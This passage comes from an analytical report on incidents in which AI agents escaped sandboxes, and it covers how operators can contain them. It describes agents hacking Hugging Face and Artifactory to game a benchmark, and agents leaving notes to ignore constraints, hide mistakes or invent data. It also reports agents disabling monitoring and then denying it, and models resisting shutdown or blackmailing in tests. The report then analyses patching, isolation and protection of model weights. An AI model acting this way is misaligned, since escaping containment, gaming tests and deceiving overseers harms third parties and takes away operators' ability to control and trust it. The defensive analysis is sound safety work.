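Some of the tasks that no model has solved may still be possible. According to Wijk and colleagues, the benchmark's designers think 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved through the intended flaw, which is more than the share that no model has solved. The figures may differ because OpenAI didn't check which flaw an agent had used, so agents may have solved some tasks in other ways.

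OpenAI also found that agents with more reasoning effort, meaning a larger allowance of text for thinking and acting, were more likely to join the board. Some had far larger allowances than its public products offer. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) calls the combination of an impossible task and plenty of time and money "a recipe for disaster". The effects of an impossible task and a large allowance are hard to separate, because agents stop when they solve their task, so an impossible one also gives them more time to misbehave.

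OpenAI describes the incident as a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But it also says that, at the scale of its training, it is hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. Other companies that train agents on huge numbers of tasks probably have the same difficulty.

A model may also break out of its sandbox when its task is going well but its instructions conflict. OpenAI describes a long-running model that found a real improvement on a public benchmark for training small language models quickly. Staff had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to submit them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then published the result.

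### What the agents wrote

To learn why agents joined the Hugging Face attack, Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol label the reasons that 100 of them gave in their written reasoning. All 100 joined in the hour when the most agents did. Many had more than one reason:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
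| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

None of these reasons is about survival or escaping OpenAI's control. However, the investigators didn't have time to check the labels in detail, and Sol had itself taken part in the attack.

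The agents were interested in the scorer because they mistakenly thought a judge would check how they got their answers. Within four hours, agents on the board had a cheat that gave them the secret string for any ExploitGym task. But they had read about the judge in the benchmark's paper, so they thought they also needed a convincing fake exploit. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to fool the judge. OpenAI wasn't using a judge, so the agents could have passed by just submitting the strings.

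The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise. The warning doesn't seem to have stopped the cheating, and it gave the agents a reason to attack whatever they thought was enforcing the rule. OpenAI calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which seems right, because the actions were aimed at passing the test and largely disregarded what it was supposed to measure.

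The agents also knew they were breaking the rules. Mythos 5 had kept writing that the internet around it was simulated, but Wijk and colleagues found no OpenAI agent that decided hacking Hugging Face was part of its task. One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Some agents observed limits. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset. Another vetoed the idea because it would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get access), and the first agent obeyed. But this restraint rarely changed much. In about 1,300 transcripts, at most six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

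### Were they after computing power or time?

The agents collected resources. Two thirds of the 100 agents in the table were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and agents had already taken over a rented cloud computer because it gave them better internet access. *OpenAI Model Told Itself It Was ‘Freed’ From Human Control* (Global Market News, 2026) describes a much smaller case, in which a model assigned a routine question about earnings in a California county found somebody's key to an online service in public code and used it without permission.

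In July, though, the agents lacked information and access, and they mostly used what they took to get more of both. If a shortage of time had caused the misbehavior, agents with larger budgets should have misbehaved less, but they misbehaved more. This isn't decisive, since a longer run also gives an agent more chances to misbehave.

A desire for more computing power is still the most direct reason for a model to start a copy of itself, and it might matter more in ordinary company work than it did in these tests. An agent with a deadline and a job it could split into parts would benefit from ten helpers, but they wouldn't help with an impossible task.

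### What reduced the behaviour

In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software of Codex, its public coding tool, could cut attacks on infrastructure by more than 99% compared with the short, generic instructions OpenAI had been giving research models.

This is hard to explain if the models had strong aims of their own that they would pursue under any instructions. It fits a model that does whatever seems to count towards success, where clear limits change what counts. But OpenAI tested the instructions and the software together, so it isn't clear which caused the result. OpenAI doesn't say which models it tested, and it stopped running the research model on July 25, so the result may not apply to the model that did most of the attacking. The instructions may also be less effective late in a very long run. Anthropic's reminders to Mythos 5 lost much of their effect within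 three turns.

A small rate can still matter at this scale. If only 1% as many agents had attacked Hugging Face, there would have been about seven instead of 700. Seven agents would have had trouble finding each other and dividing up the work, but it took only one to discover the working login tokens.

Training can also change how a model behaves when nobody has given it the right instructions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on older Claude models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair, which gives it the chance to blackmail him.

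The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations. Its average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons lowered the rate to about 3%.

The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. These didn't resemble the tests, since the AI wasn't the one tempted and had no tools, but they worked about as well as the best of the other data with about one twenty-eighth as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader set of alignment tests. In a separate experiment, the researchers used stories about AIs behaving well and documents about Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should act. The blackmail rate fell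 from 65% to 19%, and further experiments suggested that such gains survive later reinforcement learning.

These results are encouraging, but they concern a different problem from the one at OpenAI. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training tasks that encourage it, and OpenAI's training had included such tasks. They also worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and they can't rule out harmful behaviour their tests miss.

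Later events support their caution. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but two later models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, still broke into real companies' systems during security tests. The training did not prevent these incidents, though it may have made them less frequent or less severe.

### Signs of lasting aims

As of early December 2026, none of the incidents disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI shows a model trying to keep running for its own sake. The most suggestive evidence comes from six further cases OpenAI published in September, all from training or evaluation.

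In one incident, an unreleased research model was working on jobs too long for its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so it wrote summaries to let the next instance continue the work. According to Global Market News, OpenAI found 27 summaries containing unrelated instructions to ignore normal constraints, adopt a different identity or behave as if freed from a chatbot's usual role. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, reports what appears to be the same case, in which a model removed the "obligation to be subservient".

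The task-driven explanation doesn't account for this well, because the instructions had nothing to do with the job. The model may have been imitating the many prompts on the internet that tell a chatbot it is free, since some of its notes resembled them. The notes also went only to the next instance on the same job, which is much less serious than setting up a copy elsewhere. OpenAI says that the cases are individual examples and don't show how often such things happen.

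Another of the six cases is easier to explain. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left notes telling later instances to hide mistakes from the user, and once to invent missing data without admitting it. This deception helps a model look successful. It also weakens a reassuring finding about the July attack, that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October that agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them then denied it. A model with lasting aims would have good reason to weaken monitoring, but so would a model if the monitoring was obstructing its task.

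Resistance to being shut down is similarly ambiguous. Palisade Research's *Shutdown resistance* describes OpenAI models that sometimes got around a shutdown mechanism while working on a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. In the blackmail test, one model that Kutasov and colleagues quote wrote that it had to avoid being decommissioned in order to pursue the goal in its instructions. In both cases the models were protecting themselves, but apparently so that they could carry out what they had been assigned to do.

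Another explanation, suggested by Kutasov and colleagues, is that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about disobedient AIs. In one of their tests, Claude behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. A model could therefore act out self-preservation without a stable wish to survive, although the operator's immediate problem would be much the same.

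Some evidence also counts against self-preservation. In July, several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs or ruin their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent with a very large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after others pressed it. Many of these agents believed they had already lost their own chance of passing, so they had less to give up. Ending one run also didn't end the model, which was running thousands of others. The experiments are therefore evidence against agents trying to preserve their own runs, but they don't rule out an aim that all the agents shared.

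### Could a task lead to a lasting copy?

A copy can keep running even if it didn't start with a wish to last. An agent might start a few helpers and run out of budget before shutting them down, and nobody else would shut them down if nobody knew about them. On July 19, agents used a key that earlier agents had left behind, and there is no sign that the earlier agents meant to leave it for a different model.

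Some tasks also have no natural end, like the Shanghai agents' job of keeping a service available. As long as an agent treats such a job as ongoing, it has a reason to make its copies durable.

Loyalty between agents could have the same effect. The simplest task-driven explanation is that each agent acts to finish its own task, but the July agents often helped others without getting anything in return. An agent like that might keep a copy running after its own task was over because another agent's task was unfinished.

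However, the July agents had extraordinary access and apparently didn't copy any model. They already had many peers on the message board, so extra copies would have added little. They also put most of their effort into deceiving a scoring program, whereas a lasting rogue deployment has to stay hidden from people. An agent that starts one just to finish a job may not bother to hide it well.

It seems likely, then, that a task-driven model would sometimes start unsanctioned copies under conditions such as a job that more agents would help with, easy access to the model, and no clear instruction against copying. The copies would probably be few and badly hidden, but they might still run for weeks if nobody was looking. The large, carefully concealed deployment that Greenblatt fears most would need a model with a much longer-lasting goal, and there is little evidence so far that any model has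 one.

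## How much does patching reduce the risk?

Patching blocks a model's easiest attack, which is to look up a published flaw and exploit it before the operator has installed the fix. It helps much less against a model that can find unpublished flaws itself, as OpenAI's agents could.

### The exposed period

Normally, whoever discovers a flaw reports it privately to the software's maker, the maker releases a fix, and each organisation that runs the software then has to install it. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder by convention publishes the flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a fix comes out if that is sooner, which gives users time to update.

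The *exposed period* runs from when an attacker could know of the flaw until the operator has removed it from its machines. For most outside criminals, it starts when the software's maker publishes the flaw or releases the fix. For a model working inside the operator, it may start weeks earlier, because staff may have recorded the flaw somewhere the model can read.

An operator can sometimes shorten the period without waiting for the maker by blocking the faulty function or switching the program off. OpenAI did both in July.

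### How long it lasts in practice

Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner than they did in 2018. Google's security firm Mandiant tracks the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the average as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative number means that exploitation began before the fix was released, which Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes as routine.

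This average covers only flaws that somebody exploited, so it doesn't mean that attackers use every new flaw immediately. When attackers exploit a flaw before a fix is available, installing the fix quickly can protect only the organisations they haven't reached yet.

Defenders are much slower, and getting slower. Verizon's 2026 breach report covers more than 13,000 organisations and includes data on flaws that CISA, the American government's cybersecurity agency, lists as known to have been used by attackers. The median time to patch one fully was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, according to CyberScoop. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of these flaws, down from 38%. In the same report, exploiting flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common way into a network, for the first time in 19 years. The data end in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026),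 so they predate Mythos Preview and the other models that can build exploits reliably.

The security company Qualys supplied more than a billion patching records for that report. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, by Qualys researcher Abbasi (2026), describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Qualys sells tools for managing flaws, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but the trend is clear from the figures alone.

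A leading AI company should be able to patch in fewer than 43 days, though it's hard to know how many fewer. OpenAI calls the Linux flaw its agents used on July 19 "recent" but doesn't say how many days it had been public.

The American government has responded by asking for faster repair of fewer flaws. In a directive to federal agencies on June 10, CISA (2026) warned that AI may further shorten the time between a fix's release and attackers exploiting the flaw. According to Help Net Security's *CISA orders federal agencies to “patch smarter”*, the directive requires agencies to fix the most urgent flaws within three days and check whether attackers have already used them. Urgency depends on whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. AFCEA, a defence technology association,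 reports that CISA found only about 1% of agencies' flaws needed a fix within three days, and more than 60% could wait for the next system update.

This fits the claim badly, though it seems sensible for an agency worried about foreign hackers. An agent in a sandbox is already inside the network, so it makes no difference whether a machine faces the internet. A Linux flaw that only helps someone who can already run programs on the machine might rank low on CISA's list, even though it is the kind of flaw such an agent needs.

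Ordinary severity scores have the same weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65925* (2026), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue, describes a flaw, rated 6.5 out of 10 or "medium", that let certain users make Artifactory request addresses it shouldn't. The entry doesn't link this flaw to OpenAI's agents. But if a company relies on Artifactory to keep agents off the internet, a flaw of this kind could let them reach it, whatever its score. An AI company therefore needs to rank flaws itself and put those in the software that confines its agents first.

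### What faster patching buys

Some simple arithmetic shows how much speed helps. As an illustration, suppose an operator's software has 40 serious flaws a year that become known, and each stays open for 14 days. On average, 40 × 14 / 365, or about 1.5, are open at any moment. If the flaws arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − e^(−1.5), or about 78%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

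| Serious flaws a year | Days each stays open | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 43 | 4.7 | 99% |
| 40 | 14 | 1.5 | 78% |
| 40 | 2 | 0.2 | 20% |
| 400 | 2 | 2.2 | 89% |

In the 43-day row, only the first column is invented. The 43 days is Verizon's median time to patch, used here as if it were an average. An operator that patches at that pace would almost always have an unpatched flaw, while one that patches in two days would have none most of the time.

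The assumption of independent arrivals is wrong in practice, because flaws come in bunches. A maker may release fixes for a dozen at once, or a researcher may look closely at a neglected program and find several. Bunching doesn't change the average number open, but it means more days with none and more days with several. That lowers the chance in the last column. It also gives an agent more flaws to choose from on days when several are open, including some it could combine.

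The table's figures are also for an agent that looks for open flaws only once, but some of OpenAI's agents ran for days. An agent that works for five days can use any flaw that is open when it starts or appears before it finishes, which adds five days to the exposed period. For 40 flaws a year, the chance that it finds at least one open is then about 88% with 14-day patching and 54% with two-day patching. Patching in two days still helps, but much less than it does in the table.

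Most open flaws are of no use to a particular agent, because it can't reach the affected program or fails to exploit the flaw. If only one in ten is usable, the chance that a usable flaw is open at a given moment falls to about 14% with 14-day patching and 2% with two-day patching. Nobody outside the companies knows the real fraction, and it probably rises with every new model.

### OpenAI's repair in early July

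OpenAI's repair of Artifactory is close to a natural experiment, because the company fixed a service that agents had taken over and then ran more agents against it.

Responders made the repair quickly, opening a security incident at 19:50 UTC on July 5 and bringing a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 the next morning. By then OpenAI had blocked the path that gave agents administrator rights, removed the shared login from new jobs and restricted what agents could ask the service to do. But agents had been using the flaw since June 26, and nearly all of the nine days it was exposed passed before anyone at OpenAI understood that there was something to fix.

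The May flaw stayed open even longer. Artifactory stayed in service for about 40 days after a team at OpenAI noticed agents on the internet. If the team knew which mistake had let the agents out, a known flaw went unrepaired for about as long as it does at the median organisation in Verizon's data.

The new restrictions seemed to work at first. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. OpenAI resumed its security tests on July 7, and at 00:06 on July 8, just under 47 hours after the repair, agents reached a public website through what OpenAI describes as a separate, previously unknown flaw. The 47-hour figure overstates how long the repair withstood testing, because the tests were paused for part of that time. The first agents in the records that Wijk and colleagues examined started at about 21:00 on July 7, so the repaired service may have resisted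 the new batch of agents for only about three hours.

The repair did better at protecting administrator rights. Agents tried to regain them on July 9 and failed. They succeeded only on July 13, a week after OpenAI had blocked the first flaw, by exploiting yet another unknown one. A week's delay helps if the operator uses it to look for further flaws, but OpenAI's staff thought the problem was over.

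JFrog, which makes Artifactory, gives a more favorable account. Its *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) says that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event". JFrog doesn't specify which event it counts from, and it has an obvious interest in the matter. The statement may well be true, but "fully patched" only means that the operator has installed every existing fix. Doing so would not have protected against the flaw the agents used on July 13, for which no fix existed.

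The episode is an imperfect test because OpenAI changed several things at once, and Artifactory may have had more undiscovered flaws than most programs. The number of agents was also extraordinary. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU hours (a GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour), which few attackers could afford. If finding a new flaw costs that much, an operator gains a lot by patching the known ones, because attackers then have only expensive options left.

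However, the cost matters less when the attacker is the operator's own model, because the operator pays for the chips. Agents also lose little when an attempt fails. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face attack achieved nothing, and that the agents just tried something else. When a program has several flaws, patching one stops an attacker who knows no others, but only delays an attacker who keeps searching.

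Operators also have to keep installing fixes. On September 2, CISA added another Artifactory flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are using. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) lists the versions that fixed the medium-rated flaw in July among those affected, so a company that had updated promptly in the summer was vulnerable again by September.

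### When models find flaws faster than people fix them

Developers can reduce the risk from unknown flaws by finding and fixing them before a model exploits them, and the same models are very good at finding them. OpenAI is building tools that use its models to test its research systems regularly and help repair the flaws they find, and it aims to make this process continuous. So far, the difficulty has been in repairing flaws after they are found.

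Anthropic has published the best figures on this, from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in important software with Mythos Preview. By May 22, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Most of those 6,202 are probably real. Reviewers, nearly all from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6% as flaws, but agreed with the model's rating in only 62.4% of cases.

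People could not report and fix the flaws as fast as they were found. By that date, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but this presumably covers only flaws already patched, so it would not yet include the slow cases.

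The backlog has since grown. These are Anthropic's totals for flaws of all severities:

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between the May totals and the later ones, the share of flaws that were patched doubled, but the number still open roughly tripled. The May totals come from Openwall (2026), a security project, and the later ones from a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updates.

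In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of fixes: the 90-day period had barely begun, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the system really was overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026), security expert Bruce Schneier called the data "fishy" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details.

The first reason no longer applies to the 1,596 flaws reported by May, because their 90 days ran out in August. Even if all 629 known fixes were for those flaws, about 970 would still be open. The true number may be lower, because some fixes are unannounced and many reports turned out to be duplicates, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains. But it would take a lot of duplicates to eliminate the backlog.

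Companies do better at patching their own code. Customers of an Anthropic security tool used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Anthropic says this is mostly because a company can change its own code directly, while much open-source software is maintained by volunteers who have to work through a formal reporting process.

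AI companies have the best models and plenty of engineers, but they still depend on others to fix some of the software they run. The two programs that OpenAI named as weak points in July, Artifactory and Linux, were both made elsewhere. An operator can fix its own copy of an open-source program without waiting for the maintainers, if it is willing to maintain the altered version. With a commercial product, it mostly has to wait for the maker to fix the flaw or do without the faulty feature.

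Finding more flaws can also make it more likely that a known one is unpatched. Several Glasswing partners told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. In the illustration, going from 40 known flaws a year to 400 would raise the chance that at least one is unpatched from 20% to 89%, even with two-day patching. The flaws were already in the software, and every fix leaves fewer of them, but for a while the operator has many more known flaws.

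### Who can read the list

A list of open flaws saves an attacker the hardest part of the work, which is finding them. The list helps weaker models most, because they might never find the flaws on their own. The July agents quickly used what others had left behind, so an operator should expect agents to use a bug report too.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners at first, and it withholds details of its findings until fixes are in wide use. For some unpublished findings, its dashboard shows only a hash, a short code computed from the report's text. Nobody can read the report from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the text, anyone can use the hash to check that the text hasn't been changed.

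These rules protect the public from criminals, but the claim is about a model exploiting the flaws itself. They don't cover which of Anthropic's own agents can read the full reports. OpenAI's plan for automated testing covers what the tools will look for, but it also leaves out which models can open the results, as well as where the results will go. Both companies may well have strict internal rules. If so, they would lose little by describing them in general terms.

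It isn't practical for operators to hide the list of unpatched flaws from agents completely, because they increasingly want models to write the fixes as well, and an agent has to know about a flaw to repair it. But operators can show the agent one flaw at a time and delete its notes when the repair is done.

An operator could also search for flaws only as fast as it can fix them, which would keep the list of unfixed flaws short. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted something like this. That is reasonable for volunteers with no dangerous agents on their machines, but riskier for an AI company, whose agents may keep searching even when its security team doesn't. The company would probably do better to search thoroughly in a few places, starting with the programs that separate its agents from the internet, and have engineers ready to fix what it finds.

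## How much do privilege limits and isolation reduce the risk?

Operators can limit what an agent gains by exploiting a flaw, even one they haven't found. If the agent's account has few permissions and its machine can contact few others, a successful exploit may get it very little. Privilege limits also help when the agent's job already lets it start a copy of itself without exploiting anything, which patching can't prevent.

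### What each limit is for

| Limit | What the operator does | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Gives each account only the permissions its task needs | An agent that misuses or takes over a program gets everything the program's account can do |
| Separate credentials | Gives each agent its own login, which expires with the run | One login works for every agent, and the logs don't show which agent used it |
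| Virtual-machine sandbox | Runs the agent's code on a simulated computer with its own operating system | An operating-system flaw gives the agent the real machine |
| Approved destinations | Blocks every connection except those to a short list of addresses | An agent that controls one machine goes on to attack others |
| Two-person approval | Makes a second employee agree before anyone can read the weights | One dishonest employee, or one stolen account, copies the weights |
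| Outbound data limits | Caps how much data can leave the data centre | Somebody who has reached the weights sends them out |

Virtual machines matter because many sandboxes are only containers, which keep programs apart but share the host machine's kernel. A kernel flaw, like the one OpenAI's agents exploited on July 19, can let a program out of a container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an agent that takes over that kernel still needs a second flaw, in the software that separates the virtual machine from the host, to get out.

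Two-person approval depends on the two approvers judging independently. If a company lets agents approve each other's requests, two agents running on the same model are hardly better than one, because whatever misled the first may well mislead the second.

### The login that OpenAI's agents shared

Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one login for Artifactory, its internal package service. OpenAI calls this a "reader" credential in its list of events, but agents could also use it to leave files, and that access was enough for the May message board.

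The June break-in also started from the shared login, which agents used to gain administrator access through a flaw. An agent with its own login could presumably have exploited the same flaw. But with separate logins, staff could have identified the responsible agent sooner and cancelled its access without cutting off everyone else. Giving each agent a private storage area, or no permission to write at all, would have done more than separate logins to prevent the message board.

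OpenAI then removed the shared login, which had too many permissions, from new jobs, but the rebuilt service still accepted some requests from agents that hadn't logged in, which left those agents with too many permissions as well. Agents used such requests to create the July message board, and later agents reused the stolen signing key, which was also in a part of the service that needed no login.

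In the July 19 attacks, agents obtained credentials that let them create public entry points to the network, so they could change the boundary that was supposed to contain them. OpenAI has since reduced what it calls "standing privileges", permissions that an account keeps even when its current job doesn't need them.

### Barriers with a shared weakness

Operators use several barriers so an agent that gets past one still faces another. How much this helps depends on whether the barriers fail for separate reasons.

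Suppose three barriers stand between an agent and the internet, and each has a one in ten chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. But if all three depend on one shared service and fail whenever it does, the chance could be as high as one in ten, the same as with a single barrier.

Even a small overlap makes it much more likely that all three barriers fail. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the shared service fails and disables all three, and that the rest of each barrier's 10% risk is independent. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.1%, nearly eleven times the 0.1% for fully independent barriers.

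OpenAI's set-up in July was close to the bad case. The sandboxes had no internet connection, the network separately restricted outgoing traffic, and the agents were supposed to have no contact with each other. Artifactory undermined all three barriers because every sandbox could send it requests, agents could leave files in it, and it had its own route to the internet. OpenAI had tested this sandbox beforehand, according to its summary of the incident.

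OpenAI concluded that operators should not assume any single control is fully robust, and that they need independent controls to prevent, detect and limit attacks. It also warned that gaps can appear when several unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. Controls that start out independent may therefore come to share a weakness, even if nobody makes an obvious mistake.

Even if each agent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through the barriers, about ten out of 10,000 would succeed, and they could tell the rest how if they had a way to leave notes. The number of agents matters less if the barriers either hold or fail for all agents alike, but a larger group is still more likely to find any weakness that exists.

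### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made its first changes on July 20, when it required all jobs in the affected research environment to use small virtual machines and initially blocked all their outgoing connections. It later removed Artifactory from that environment.

In August it described a more lasting design. Risky jobs are not allowed to connect to the internet, either directly or through another service, though some can use a stored copy of web pages. One set of network controls surrounds each sandbox, and a separate set surrounds the whole cluster. Further controls are meant to stop a job from changing its network boundary. The design is intended to leave agents few or no routes out, even if they take over an entire cluster.

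These changes address the July failures directly, but on September 20 an agent in training still escaped its isolation. It was working on a search task and was supposed to see only an offline copy of the web. It found a gap in the filtering of the service that looks up internet addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026), this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing the August upgrades, but it may not have been the only one. Transluce, a research organisation, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on September 19 and 20.

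The chatbot case had much milder consequences than the events in July, but the weakness was similar, because a supporting service again gave an agent a way out. OpenAI had said in August that one compromised service should not be enough to give an agent internet access. It had also said it was still putting the new requirements in place, so the gap may reflect an unfinished design rather than a bad one. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's admission that its safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". A safety case is the argument that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, and one of the main premises of OpenAI's was false.

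OpenAI then went further and said it will no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training, as Campbell (2026) reported on October 23 in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published the same day, describes an offline environment with several layers of isolation. The company had its strongest models attack the new boundaries and reports that they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated.

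OpenAI found these weaknesses in its own tests, which is much better than learning of them from a victim, but it had already strengthened these boundaries, some of them more than once, and its models kept finding ways through. By November the company no longer expected isolation to be enough. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that the July incident showed that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the post behind that report, treats sandboxes as one layer of protection alongside alignment, monitoring and safeguards that block dangerous actions.

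### The cost to research

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the stronger security "has incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Right after the July incident, the company paused its most advanced models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a limited way to run code, then checked the jobs one at a time to decide which could resume.

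OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August, and many Astra jobs had to wait for staff to move them to the new environment. Staff moved safety and alignment work first. The second pause, in September, covered training, testing and any tool use by the most capable models. On October 23, four weeks after disclosing that pause, OpenAI explained how it was resuming frontier training.

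OpenAI hasn't published a separate figure for the overhead of isolation. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the new controls add 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, but OpenAI gives roughly that figure for monitoring alone. Outside experts quoted in the article estimate that the computing used to investigate the hack cost $4 million to $15 million. That is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the weeks of delay probably matter more.

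Some of the delay wasn't due to isolation, because OpenAI was also improving its monitoring and gathering evidence about its models' alignment. But isolation has continuing drawbacks. Agents without internet access can't download a package or look something up unless somebody has put a copy inside their environment, and every new service that makes their work easier is another possible way out.

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay on security at AI companies, argues that proposals which ignore the burden on staff will lead to inaction. It suggests applying controls first to in-house models that pose more risk than the company's best public one. This seems sensible, since those models are the most likely to lack safeguards and to have access to training systems. It would also let a company learn how burdensome the controls are before applying them everywhere.

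### Keeping the weights inside

Before 2026, the best-known public work on securing model weights was mostly about theft by people. A study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, drew on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. It set out five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking institutions, and level 5 is meant to stop their top-priority operations.

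RAND pointed out that most people and programs that use a model don't need to read its weights freely. They can send requests through a *copy-resistant interface*, which returns the model's answers but not its weights. RAND included such restrictions at level 3. Level 4 adds *allowlisting*, which lets a machine run only approved programs, and hardware-enforced limits on outbound data.

Allowlisting should work well on the machines that store weights, because those machines do a few predictable jobs. It is much harder to use in an agent's sandbox, where the agent often has to write and run new programs.

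According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the leading companies' security was roughly at level 3 by 2026, and some companies had adopted parts of level 4. In February, Anthropic reported that it used allowlisting and limited outbound data, though it enforced the limit through its network and not in hardware. An attacker who gains control of the network equipment might be able to lift such a limit. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the research model's weights to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the keys that protect them.

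Level 3 covers insiders, but RAND had human insiders in mind. According to the essay, the newest models' hacking skills may now rival those of some of the best-resourced attackers. An operator's own agent with those skills and an insider's access doesn't fit neatly into any of the levels, and level 3 may be too low for it.

Outbound limits work because weights are so large. RAND assumed that leading models take up terabytes and would keep growing. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so the time to send it is:

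- at 100 megabits a second, 8,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours
- at 1 megabit a second, 8,000,000 seconds, or about 93 days.

A typical company takes about 10 days to detect an intrusion. In that time, an attacker could easily finish the faster transfer but would get only about a tenth of the way through the slower one. The limit protects smaller models less. The 119-gigabyte Qwen model from Palisade's experiments would take about 11 days to send at 1 megabit a second.

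A limit that low may be practical for a research cluster. One megabit a second is about 125,000 characters of plain text every second, far more than any team could read, and the limit needn't slow incoming data. The limit would not be practical for the machines that serve millions of customers, which also have to hold the weights, so there the operator has to rely more on copy-resistant interfaces and on noticing unusual traffic. The limit must also apply to all outgoing traffic combined, because separate allowances for each connection would add up.

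Encryption could provide another barrier. The Decoder describes an earlier OpenAI proposal to keep weights encrypted until they are loaded onto a chip, and to let only authorised chips decrypt them. A thief who copied the file would then be unable to run the model, at least without also stealing the keys.

These measures make it much harder for a model to set itself up outside its operator's data centre, but they do little to stop an agent from attacking other companies. Commands and passwords are tiny compared with model weights, so they fit under any limit on outbound data that lets normal work continue. Preventing such attacks depends on which destinations the agent is allowed to contact.

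### Copies that never leave

Outbound limits do little against a rogue deployment inside the data centre, because the weights don't have to leave it. The operator can't slow its internal network in the same way, since it constantly has to load weights onto its own chips, and at 1 megabit a second each load would take three months. Encryption also does little here, because the data centre's chips are authorised to decrypt the weights.

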